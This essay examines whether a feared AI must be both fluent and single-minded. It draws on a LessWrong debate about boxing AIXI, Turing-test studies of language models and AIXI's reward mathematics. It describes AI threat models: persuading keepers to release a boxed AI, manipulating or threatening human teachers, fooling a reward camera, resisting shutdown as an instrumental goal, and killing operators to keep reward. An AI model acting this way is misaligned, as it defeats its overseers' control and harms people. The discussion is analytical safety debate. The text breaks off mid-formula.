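# Must a dangerous AI be both fluent in language and single-minded in pursuing a goal, and can one machine be both?

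## The argument and the two machines it names

Researchers who worry about the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) fear a machine that is more capable than people and pursues a goal nobody meant to give it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, did much to develop this worry. Its research programme, the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, predicts that AI systems will eventually exceed humans in general reasoning ability if progress continues. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of "superintelligent": "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Some critics reply that no such machine is possible, and others that competent engineers would build it to do what they want. A less familiar objection, which doesn't depend on either point, is that the machine people fear may really be two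 different machines.

The objection comes from a comment on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early debate over AI risk took place. A user called TheAncientGeek posted it under *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, published there in April 2014 by Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The comment argued that an AI dangerous in the way MIRI supposes seems to need both the eloquence of a program that can pass a demanding Turing test and the relentlessness of AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that does nothing but maximise reward. TheAncientGeek wrote that these models "need to be shown to be compatible", and that calling both of them AI does not show that they are.

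The comment is only a few lines long and leaves its terms unexplained.

### The talker and the maximiser

In a Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether the partner is a person or a machine. Easy versions give an untrained judge five minutes. TheAncientGeek wrote of a "Strong AI Turing Test passer" without giving any rules for the test. The most sensible reading is that the machine must pass for a person in a long text conversation with expert judges who are trying to expose it, because hardly anyone would be alarmed by a program that fooled a casual judge for five minutes.

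Such a test measures fluency, the ability to hold an open-ended conversation in natural language as well as a person does. The comment uses the word "eloquence", which means more than fluency. An eloquent speaker changes what listeners believe or do, and many fluent people persuade nobody. Language models are the programs that now come closest to fluency. Developers train them to predict the next piece of text, and they write by sampling from their predictions. The comment predates them, and its author had an imagined machine in mind.

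AIXI belongs to a different tradition. Technically, an agent is anything that takes in observations and puts out actions. Sunehag and Hutter (2015) describe the usual setup, in which the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward in each cycle, the agent responds with an action, and the designer wants the agent to accumulate as much reward as possible. Reinforcement learning trains a system to be more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Marcus Hutter devised AIXI as the theoretical ideal of this approach. It predicts what will happen using every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can fully carry out this calculation, but programmers have written rough approximations that play small games such as Pac-Man.

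AIXI chooses its actions solely by expected reward, which makes it the standard picture of single-minded goal pursuit: choosing every action only by how much it advances one fixed goal. The goal is "arbitrary" because the mathematics doesn't limit what the reward is for. When a sceptic in the thread asked what puts the reward into AIXI's input, the answer was a human operator. An operator could reward winning at chess or making paperclips, and the same machine would pursue either.

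The distinction between final and instrumental goals explains why people connect a maximiser with escape and persuasion. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines the thesis that a wide range of ends have common means, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, and its results support part of that thesis. Gallow finds that even when final desires are picked at random, rational choice leans towards options that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. If something like the full thesis holds, a paperclip maximiser might try to escape confinement in order to make more paperclips, even if it didn't value freedom for its own sake.

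Boxing means confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel, such as text on a screen. Eloquence matters here because a machine that can only output text can do harm only through the people who read it.

### The dispute in the thread

Armstrong's post was already about a boxed AI. He asked his readers to imagine an evil superintelligence that may do one thing only, which is to design possible future worlds and show them to human inspectors, who then approve or reject them. The machine's constraints force it to carry out every step honestly, so its only freedom lies in choosing which worlds to show. It uses that freedom to build a "siren world", irresistible to the inspector and full of hidden misery. All the harm passes through persuasion. (Armstrong then drops the AI from the story: siren worlds exist among the possible worlds anyway, and an unrestricted search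 for the most appealing one could turn them up.)

The commenters then discussed whether dangerous AI was a realistic prospect at all. One held that a program designed by people either works as they intended or fails too chaotically to take over the world. The reply was that the mathematically simplest general agents, such as AIXI, maximise a quantity, and their equations contain nothing about peace, freedom, happiness or love. Another commenter, eli_sennesh, defended this argument and added that anyone could download a crude but working general intelligence, an approximation of AIXI, and that making it superhuman would only require adding a planet's worth of computing power.

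That claim drew scorn, some of it well informed. A participant who had programmed such an approximation thought a planet's worth was probably too little. The part of the program that predicts relies mostly on the latest data and barely connects events that are far apart. The part that plans has to consider every available action at least once, which is hopeless when there are very many. Another commenter calculated that for writing, if an action is a text of one thousand characters, each a letter or a space, there are 27 to the power of 1,000 possible actions, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

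The discussion mixed the question of whether AIXI is an example of a dangerous AI with the question of whether a box would make it harmless. One participant reported that Hutter concedes in a short sentence of his textbook that AIXI might overpower its operators to gain more reward, but sets the matter aside as outside the book's scope. The participant listed three things AIXI might do once it controlled its own reward: press its reward button for ever, fly off to somewhere with a lasting supply of energy and press it there, or kill everyone who could switch it off. He thought the first was most likely because AIXI, as he understood it, has no belief that its hardware is a "me", and so would not foresee that pulling out the power cord ends the reward. He added that it could do a good deal of damage before it ended up just pressing the button.

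TheAncientGeek claimed that nobody had discovered anything dangerously unfriendly, or anything that couldn't be boxed, and asked how AIs were going to get out. Eli_sennesh answered that AIXI was such a discovery, and offered to run an approximation of it on a university server and publish the logs of its misbehaviour. But he conceded that an agent can be confined if no information about the outside leaks in, because it will never infer that an outside exists. He added that such an agent would be of little use for anything beyond Pac-Man.

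The comment about the two machines was a reply to TheAncientGeek, who had asked how AIXI could infer that it is in a box when it cannot conceive of its own existence, and how it could talk its way out when it cannot talk.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, with the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. A boxed AI can do serious harm only by getting people to release it or to act for it, and conversation is its only means of doing so.
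2. The feared AI must therefore be eloquent.
3. It must also pursue some arbitrary goal relentlessly, since otherwise it would have no strong reason to get out and no reason to persist against objections.
4. The model for eloquence is a machine that passes a strong Turing test, and passing the test does not require relentless pursuit of anything.
5. The model for relentless pursuit is AIXI, which cannot talk and cannot conceive of its own existence.
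6. The fact that people call both machines "AI" is no evidence that one machine can have both traits.
7. So those who assert the danger owe a demonstration that the traits are compatible.

A shared name does not show that one machine can be both fluent and single-minded, so anyone who warns of such a machine has to prove that it is possible. This step in the argument rests on the sound principle that two properties can each exist without ever existing together. Some metals float on water, and some stay solid above 3,000 degrees Celsius, but no metal does both. Someone who warned of a floating, heatproof metal could cite lithium, which floats, and tungsten, which withstands the heat, but those examples would not show that one metal can do both.

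Under MIRI's definition, a superintelligence is better than the best human brains in practically every field, so it is presumably better at persuasion too, and therefore eloquent. But the definition doesn't show that such a machine can exist, and TheAncientGeek could still ask whether anything that meets it can be as single-minded as AIXI.

The opening premise is easier to attack because it assumes that somebody has boxed the AI. One participant pointed out that a program connected to a car or an aeroplane can be at least as dangerous as a bad driver or pilot without conversing at all. Another replied that such a program is merely malfunctioning, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, worries about an AI that pursues unfriendly goals very competently. That is a fair reason to narrow the subject to competent, hostile AIs, but it does not show that such an AI has to work through speech.

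TheAncientGeek applied his distinction in another exchange. People who fear an AI that can talk its way out of a box already assume that it understands language, he argued, so its makers should not need to invent a separate device to interpret their instructions properly. An AI like AIXI cannot form the idea that it is in a box, so the box will hold it, and it does not matter if its goals are wrong. He asked which combination of assumptions was the problem. In his view, the fear depends on using the first machine's linguistic skill to explain an escape, then ignoring that skill to explain a misunderstood instruction.

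### What the others replied

The most substantial answer was that a superintelligent AI would develop linguistic competence as needed, but that nobody knows how to write the program so that this competence governs its motives. This counts against treating the two machines as separate designs. If language is useful for nearly any goal, a capable enough learner with a fixed goal will pick it up as a means to that goal, and understanding what people mean would not change the goal. The more general claim, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, is known as the orthogonality thesis. The answer doesn't fully meet the demand for a demonstration, though, because it starts from a machine that is already superintelligent and leaves out how a goal-pursuer gets that far. TheAncientGeek also raised a good question by asking whether "code" in this answer meant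 code, train or evolve. The distinction matters because training might instil a motive, good or bad, that no programmer can write down.

A more tentative reply concerned AIXI's view of itself. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* calls the difficulty a "Cartesian barrier", a built-in separation between the reasoner and its world that lets only sensory data and actions through. One commenter was "not so sure" that this makes AIXI helpless, since it may learn to behave as if it were part of the universe even with the separation in its code. If so, half of the fifth premise fails, but the half about talking still stands.

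One participant said it is safe to run approximations of AIXI in boxes today because they need too much computation to do anything significant on existing hardware. Another expected such a program to drop a rock on itself, just to see what happens, long before it learned enough to be dangerous. Even eli_sennesh predicted that not much would happen in his proposed server experiment, but he attributed this to limited computing power rather than any innate friendliness in the algorithm. That distinction is correct, and it limits what anyone can conclude from the weakness of these programs. It also left his opponents without the example of innate unfriendliness they had asked for, a program that does something destructive in pursuit of a goal that is not obviously destructive.

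### Three meanings of "compatible"

The two sides talked past each other partly because "compatible" can mean at least three things. The combination of eloquence and single-minded goal pursuit may be coherent, meaning that one machine could have both without contradiction. It may be buildable, meaning that people could produce it by known methods. Or it may be likely, meaning that ordinary training would probably produce it without anyone trying to.

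Within two comments, one exchange in the thread shifts from whether an AI could be both fluent and single-minded to how likely such an AI is. A participant who was challenged to name something both unfriendly and hard to contain offered an intelligent, charismatic psychopath. TheAncientGeek replied that prisons hold most people well enough, then asked how likely an AI is to be psychopathic if nobody designed it to be. Both remarks were reasonable, but they addressed different questions and neither answered the other. The psychopath is also imperfect evidence on the first question, because a human psychopath has many passing wants and no single fixed goal.

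Showing that a machine is coherent takes only definitions and conceptual argument, and one consistent description is enough, even if nobody could ever run the machine. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist both as "theoretical impractical agents such as AIXI" and as physically possible agents in the real world. The theoretical agents bear only on coherence. The physically possible ones come closer to showing that such an agent could be built, but something can be physically possible and still beyond every known method, like the human brain, which no laboratory can make.

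To show that a machine can be both fluent and single-minded, one would need to explain how training could give a fluent system a goal without making it less fluent, or, better, produce a working example. One example would be enough, even if researchers built it on purpose. But that example would be very little evidence that such machines are likely. Judging that requires looking at systems that developers trained for ordinary purposes and seeing how often, and how strongly, both traits appear together.

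An AI that is both fluent and single-minded can be likely only if it can be built, and it can be built only if the idea is coherent. But being coherent doesn't make it buildable, and being buildable doesn't make it likely. Proof that the two traits contradict each other would rule the machine out permanently. If present systems lack one of the traits, that is evidence that such a machine is unlikely and weak evidence that it can't be built, but no evidence that the idea is incoherent.

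### Who owes what

TheAncientGeek claimed only that nobody had shown the combination to be possible. This shifts the burden of proof to those who say it is. Readers who accept every step of his argument can decline to believe in the feared machine until someone makes the case for it, but they cannot conclude that it is impossible.

How much the other side has to show depends on what it claims. Gallow quotes Bostrom's view that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". Anyone who defends that view by appealing to a fluent and single-minded machine has to show that such a machine is likely. A participant in the thread took a more modest position. Asked whether he was claiming that a superintelligence would probably be dangerous or was only worried that it might be, he answered that the probability was too high to ignore and that he had never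 seen anything drive it below 20 per cent. He has to show much less than Bostrom does. His worry stands if the combination is coherent and there is some real prospect of building it, though the figure of 20 per cent would still need its own defence.

The burden of proof can also fall on the sceptic. TheAncientGeek went on to call AIXI "eminently boxable", and nobody in the thread seriously disputed that as a remark about the slow programs of 2014. But suppose someone proposes to run a far more powerful goal-pursuer and says the safeguard is that such machines cannot talk. That person must prove that the two traits cannot combine, for the same reason TheAncientGeek gave. The separate existence of a talker and a maximiser does not show whether one machine can be both.

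## What a machine that passes a strong Turing test can do, and what the test leaves open

TheAncientGeek described his talker only by the test it could pass, so what such a machine can do depends on how the test works. Turing started from a parlour game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The encyclopedia article *Turing test* quotes Turing asking whether a digital computer could do well at this game. Most experimenters now use a person and a machine, and the judge has to pick out the person. Turing predicted only that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

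Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that there are many Turing-like tests with different rules, not a single Turing test. He uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's contrast between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". In friendly conversation, an ordinary person chats with the machine, perhaps only once, and may have no interest in exposing it. In aggressive probing, an AI expert conducts a sophisticated experiment. The same machine could pass with the ordinary person and fail with the expert, so a report that a machine "passed the Turing test" means little unless we know who the judge was.

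### What makes a test strong

A longer test is harder to pass because the judge has more earlier answers to check each new one against. Expert judges know where current programs go wrong, and if they are trying to expose the machine, they will test those weaknesses instead of making small talk.

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) turns these features into exact conditions. The machine must talk with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. All the judges and human competitors must have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. The judges must try in good faith to unmask the machine, and the human competitors must try to show that they are human. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human competitors. The conditions are severe, but the pass mark is lenient,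 because a machine can pass even if every judge ranks it below four out of five of the human competitors. In October 2025, the median forecast for the first pass was 10 May 2029.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass a similar test by 2029, under the terms in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). Three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece, a total of 24 hours, according to the rules quoted on a prediction-market page, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* In October 2025, forecasters answering Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave a machine an 85 per cent chance of passing.

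### How language models have done

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run the best-known series of Turing test experiments. They began with an easier form of the test, in which the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), OpenAI's model GPT-4 passed in 49.7 per cent of games with the instructions that worked best, compared with 66 per cent for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), judges who had talked to their partner for five minutes identified GPT-4 as a person 54 per cent of the time, real people 67 per cent of the time, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22 per cent of the time.

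Jones and Bergen then used a three-party version of the test, which they first reported in 2025 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. The experimenters recruited 126 students and 158 online participants and randomly assigned them to be judges or human witnesses. Each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was human. A judge who guessed blindly would pick the machine half the time.

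The result depended heavily on the instructions. When the experimenters told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same persona, reached 56 per cent. When the experimenters told the models only that they were taking part in a Turing test, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent and LLaMa to 38. ELIZA scored 23 per cent and GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, 21. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models can appear human-like but are less able to work out how to do so.

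Longer conversations did not enable judges to identify the human reliably. When Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute chats, judges still chose GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time and LLaMa 56 per cent. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found no significant effect of length when people read simulated group discussions, although readers of a transcript cannot ask trick questions.

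The longest sessions reported in 2026 took place in Finnish. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish because the language is scarce in training data and its everyday form differs considerably from its written form. They gave the model the same description of the experiment that the human players received and had it write its own role instructions. The model passed, with 17 of the 36 final verdicts right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. This result counts somewhat against Bergen's suggestion, at least for a newer model.

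The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the typical judge asked only about five questions while also answering other people's. The sample was also small. On the researchers' scale, where 1 means every judge is right and 0 means chance, the average was 0.03, but its 95 per cent margin of error works out at about 0.33 either way. Judges with a useful ability to spot the machine could have produced the same result.

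The judges' methods suggest what experts might do better. Judges who relied on slang, typos and grammar were wrong more often than right, because the model wrote convincing colloquial Finnish. Questions about the known abilities and limits of language models worked best, though the advantage narrowly missed statistical significance. Judges relied on that approach in only 24 of 178 rounds. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or training discipline.

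Human judges did better with speech and were right 73 per cent of the time in the spoken conversations of *Human or Machine?* (2026). *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute group chats. The human players left recognisable traces in what they wrote, but participants sometimes mistook a model for a person.

A sharper judge can also find differences that ordinary people miss. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) collected answers to questions about short stories from people and from GPT-5, then showed judges one of each. Human judges did only modestly better than chance. GPT-5 did far better as a judge, and a simple statistical classifier, using features such as punctuation and typos, separated the two kinds of answer with 92.5 per cent accuracy. However, the study used written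 answers rather than live chat, and a machine that knew which features gave it away could disguise some of them.

Language models have therefore beaten Turing's own target, but no published result shows one passing a strong test. That seems to be because nobody has reported a trial with two hours of questioning by expert judges, not because machines have failed one.

### The claim that machines could never converse

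As late as 2019, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) argued that mathematics rules out a machine that masters human dialogue. It gave three reasons. First, dialogue fits no known type of mathematical model, partly because what comes next depends on more than the immediately preceding state. Second, conversation varies too much for anyone to collect enough of it to train a machine. Third, much of what people mean is implicit, so a machine cannot learn correct interpretations from the words alone. The paper also held that any machine with general intelligence must be able to converse, and concluded that there could be no such machine. If the argument were right, the feared AI, both fluent and single-minded, would be impossible because no machine could be fluent.

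Language models have overcome the first two obstacles in practice. A model predicts the next piece of text from the whole conversation so far, up to some maximum length, and not just from the last word. Its training data covers a tiny fraction of possible conversations, yet it replies sensibly to sentences that nobody has written before. The third obstacle was supposed to prevent convincing conversation and has not, though it is harder to assess because people still dispute whether these programs interpret anything.

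A five-minute pass doesn't refute Landgrebe and Smith, because they wrote about mastering dialogue "in its full generality" and had already rejected Turing's 1950 version of the test as a useful criterion. They defended a similar view in 2023, and Rapaport says there is no general agreement about those later arguments. But their 2019 claim that nobody had come close to emulating dialogue is plainly out of date.

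They also said that people use language to pursue their intentions, and that a machine will develop no counterpart of intentions until someone can describe them mathematically. This bears on TheAncientGeek's two machines because it makes goals seem like a precondition of fluency. But developers made fluent programs by training them to predict text, without any mathematical theory of intentions.

### Why predicting text is enough to imitate a speaker

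Suppose a program knew how likely a person would be to give each possible reply at each point in a conversation. It could answer by sampling, which means drawing a reply at random according to those probabilities. If its answers and human answers follow the same distribution, then, as Zhao and colleagues point out, no observer, however skilled, can tell them apart better than chance. Unlike AIXI, the program never has to work out what a reply would achieve.

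Matt Mahoney, a programmer who works on data compression, connected this idea to file sizes in his *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009). A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. The best code for a text with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so a text with a probability of one in eight takes three bits. A compressor that has the probabilities wrong wastes space on average. An ideal compressor must therefore have them right, and anyone who has them can calculate how likely a reply is:

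P(reply, given the conversation so far) = P(conversation so far, then reply) ÷ P(conversation so far)

Sampling from the left-hand side produces an answer that nobody can distinguish from a human's. Mahoney concluded that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test. His argument best supports the claim that an ideal compressor could pass. A machine could also pass without being an ideal compressor, since people hold conversations without being able to say how probable their own sentences are.

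No real program has exactly the right probabilities, so it matters how much error a judge can exploit. Let D be the average number of bits per conversation that the program would waste as a compressor of human replies. If a judge sees one conversation, equally likely to involve a person or the machine, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the judge's accuracy to

½ + ½ √(D × ln 2 ÷ 2)

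If D is 0.02 bits, even a perfect judge is right at most about 54 per cent of the time. But the losses add up. A program that loses a hundredth of a bit on each character has lost 20 bits after 2,000 characters, and the formula then no longer limits the judge's accuracy. This is a mathematical reason to take long tests more seriously than short ones. A hostile judge makes the test harder, because the program has to predict well in the unusual conversations the judge steers it into, and good average performance on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that.

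The same reasoning applies to GPT-4.5's score of 73 per cent. A perfect imitation of the human witnesses would have scored 50, since judges could only have guessed. The judges were detecting a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the people, but they took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human, because the model fitted their idea of a person better than the actual people did.

### What the score measures

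*Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the Turing test directly measures whether people think a machine behaves like a person, and that it discourages a machine from appearing "inhumanly smart". A program that can instantly multiply large numbers must hide that skill, because using it would reveal that it is a machine. Jones calls the test "a game about lying" for the models.

A machine can be fluent and still fail a Turing test. GPT-4o holds a far better conversation than ELIZA, but without a persona it scored almost the same in Jones and Bergen's experiment, because it sounded like a machine. To pass a strong test, a machine must be fluent and must also keep up a false identity for hours against experts. The boxed AI in TheAncientGeek's argument would gain little from passing for a person, because its keepers already know that it is a machine. It needs them to understand and believe what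 it says. The only belief a Turing test measures is that the speaker is human, so experiments on persuasion are needed to measure whether people believe the machine's other claims.

The score doesn't depend on the machine's goals either. A program that passes must be able to discuss prisons, describe how a person would feel in one, and say what it would do to get out, because a judge might ask. Those answers are part of the imitation, and producing them gives the program no reason to try to escape.

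In a *Nature* commentary summarised in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that current language models have general intelligence even though they do not form independent goals. They compared the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answers only when asked. A reader objected that general intelligence may require the ability to form new goals and pursue them adaptively. On either view, a transcript of good answers cannot show whether the speaker has goals of its own.

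### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that sensible conversation does not prove that a machine is intelligent. He imagined a test of fixed length. People can type only so many characters in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite, and programmers could in principle write and store every sensible one. At each turn, the machine would find a stored conversation that begins exactly like the current one and type the next line from it. It would converse as sensibly as its programmers did when they wrote the stored conversations, but Block concluded that it would have no intelligence of its own because it only looks up replies.

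Nobody could build this table. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per character. At that rate, there are about 2 to the power of 20,000 sensible texts of 20,000 characters. That number has about 6,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, replies that the table's size doesn't matter. He argues that the example shows an unintelligent system could give the right outputs, and leaves open how large such a system must be. He thinks language models are unintelligent too, and that they show such a system can be a practical size. A defender of language models can reply that they cannot be storing whole conversations, because that would take too much space. They have to compute replies to questions they have never seen, and the lookup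 table doesn't show that such computing falls short of intelligence.

The table also makes it hard to say whether a machine has a goal. Suppose the programmers fill it with the lines of someone obsessed with paperclips. The machine then talks like a fanatic but has no goal, since it never considers what its words will lead to. Now suppose they fill each entry with whichever reply would, by their calculations, lead to the most paperclips. The machine still only looks things up, but everything it says serves the goal as well as talk can. Whether it counts as single-minded depends on whether "choosing" an action means weighing the consequences at the time or just reliably doing what advances the goal. Its effect on the people it talks to is the same under either definition.

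### Characters and the systems that play them

A language model is trained rather than filled in by hand, but there is a similar gap between its words and the system that produces them. *Simulators*, a 2022 LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous janus, compares a language model to a set of physical laws. The laws of physics allow both saints and murderers to exist without being either. A model trained to predict text can likewise produce many speakers, and the essay distinguishes the simulator, which does the predicting, from the characters it simulates. Such a model could simulate agents with any goal and any degree of competence up to the limit of its own ability.

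Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds gave a more cautious version of this view in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They propose describing a chatbot as playing a part, so that people can say the part "believes" or "wants" something without meaning this literally of the program. Their example is a guessing game in which the model says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. An honest human player has one object in mind throughout, but the model need not have settled on any. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. They suggest that the model can likewise keep a range of possible characters open, which the conversation gradually narrows.

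In Jones and Bergen's test, GPT-4.5 talked like a shy young person because its instructions described one. With other instructions, it could talk like an AI desperate to escape confinement, but that would be no better evidence of the model's goals than its shyness was.

An obvious objection to the role-play view is that a model playing a character can do real damage if it has real tools. If the character wants to escape, and the model can send emails, run programs and spend money, then playing the part well means sending the emails and spending the money. Shanahan and his co-authors accept this, observing that someone who has sent money to a fraudster would take little comfort in learning that the fraudster was only role-playing. The role-play view is a way of explaining the system's behavior, and it gives no assurance that the behavior will be harmless.

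The explanation can still matter for prediction. New instructions can turn the young person GPT-4.5 plays into a polite assistant, and nothing in that character gives it a reason to resist. An agent with a final goal would have a reason, because changing the agent into something else would usually leave the goal unfulfilled. A character with an escape plan might also resist if the model plays it faithfully, but only while the model keeps playing it. How dangerous the character is therefore depends on how hard it is to make the model stop playing it.

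## AIXI, the model of pure goal pursuit, and whether it could learn to talk

TheAncientGeek only sketched his talker, but his maximiser, AIXI, has an exact definition, so part of what he said about it can be settled mathematically. Marcus Hutter introduced the model in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, where he called it AIξ. It combines decision theory, which gives the best action for an agent that knows how its surroundings behave, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts data from an unknown source. AIXI uses Solomonoff's predictions in place of the knowledge that decision theory assumes.

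### The equation

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole model into one line. Time runs in numbered cycles, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. In cycle k the agent takes action aₖ, then receives observation oₖ and reward rₖ. AIXI's action is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The letters in brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over. The line is easiest to read from the right.

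Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. U is the reference machine, a general-purpose computer that runs q. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs. It has a perfect record of every past action, observation and reward, and it permanently discards any program that gets even one past observation or reward wrong.

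AIXI gives each surviving program q a weight of 2 to the power of −ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. This is the chance that ten coin flips, fed to the reference machine in place of a written program, would spell out that particular 10-bit program. Favoring shorter programs in this way is an exact form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations.

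The bracket (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life in one possible future. A reward in the final cycle counts as much as a reward now.

The alternating max and Σ signs represent AIXI's planning. For each future cycle, AIXI averages over everything the environment might send back, using the programs' weights, and assumes that it will then pick the best available action. A chess program looks ahead in a similar way, but it assumes its opponent will make the strongest reply instead of averaging over possible replies. "Arg max" means the action with the highest value, which is the one AIXI takes.

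### One quantity and any goal

AIXI is single-minded in that it chooses actions only to maximize one number, the expected total of future rewards. Observations matter only as evidence about which programs are right, and AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to increase that total. If two actions have the same expected reward, AIXI has no basis for preferring either, even if one of them would kill its operator.

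The goal is arbitrary because an operator can switch the reward from chess wins to paperclips without changing a symbol of the equation.

Strictly speaking, AIXI's final goal is always a high total in its reward input, even when the operator rewards it for making paperclips. Making paperclips serves that goal only while the input depends on them. If the operator counts paperclips with a camera, and fooling the camera yields more reward than making paperclips, AIXI will fool the camera.

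Hutter (2003) warned in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that sufficiently intelligent agents may raise their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human teachers. He considered this a problem with any intelligence superior to ours, not just AIXI. Where there are no people to manipulate, he thought AIXI might tamper with its reward input directly, but would probably resist, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. That comparison works only if AIXI can foresee that tampering would harm it, which many of its critics deny.

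### Whether AIXI can talk

Hutter's warning about AIXI threatening a teacher casts doubt on TheAncientGeek's claim that AIXI cannot talk, since threats normally take words. AIXI's definition allows it to use words, because its possible actions can be any finite list of options, including every text up to some length. In 2012 Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, whose outputs mainly controlled a loudspeaker and the motors in its limbs. This robot could make sounds, but that leaves open whether it would learn to form sentences.

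AIXI would have to learn language from nothing. Hutter compares it to an extreme version of a newborn animal, because it begins with essentially no knowledge of our world. At first it would need a teacher to guide it, or it would run out of battery. Hutter notes that Solomonoff showed in 1964 how his own system could learn grammar from correct examples alone, but adds that much remains to be done.

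An example shows how AIXI would choose its words once it had learned some. Suppose it has one cycle left and can send a reader either a polite request or a line of gibberish. It earns 1 if the reader presses a button and 0 otherwise. Only two programs fit everything it has seen. In the first, which is 10 bits long, the reader presses the button only after the request. In the second, which is 12 bits long, the reader presses it only after the gibberish, perhaps because it is a password.

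The weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, a ratio of four to one. Dividing each by their total gives 0.8 and 0.2. The request therefore has an expected reward of 0.8 and the gibberish 0.2, so AIXI sends the request.

Now suppose the operator gives a reward of 0.9 for silence. With one cycle left, AIXI stays silent, because 0.9 is more than the 0.8 it expects from sending the request. With three cycles left, staying silent earns 2.7 in total. If AIXI opens with the request instead, there is a 0.8 chance that it works, and AIXI can then repeat it and earn 3 in total. There is a 0.2 chance that the request fails, which eliminates the 10-bit program, and AIXI then sends gibberish twice and earns 2. The average is 2.8, so AIXI speaks, partly to find out what its reader responds to. If silence earned 2 per cycle, AIXI would never send a message.

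AIXI uses language only as a means to its goal. It has no preference for being polite or even for making sense, and if the two messages were a truth and a lie, it would choose between them by the same calculation.

The example skips the hardest part, narrowing all possible programs down to two. AIXI would need enough experience of readers to rule out, for instance, the many programs in which people press buttons at random. Its reward would also have to depend on readers. An AIXI that earns points only by playing Pac-Man has no reason to speak and sees no text to learn from. TheAncientGeek's remark is true of that machine, but only because of its surroundings.

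An operator could also reward the talking itself. Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 1 whenever an expert judge decides, after two hours of questions, that it is a person, and 0 otherwise. Suppose too that human behaviour is computable and that AIXI's surviving programs predict the judges accurately. AIXI compares every possible way of answering, including exactly as a person would, so it must do at least as well as a perfect imitator. It would choose every line for its effect on the verdict, including anything it said about its childhood. This machine would pass a strong Turing test and would be as single-minded as a machine can be. Coherence requires only a consistent description, and I see no contradiction in this one.

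### What AIXI would have to hear first

AIXI could only predict the judges after learning about people, and Hutter's 2003 account gives mixed news on how well it learns. The good news concerns prediction. Solomonoff proved that if a computable source produces a stream of bits, his predictor's expected squared errors, added up over all time, come to no more than about

½ × ln 2 × K

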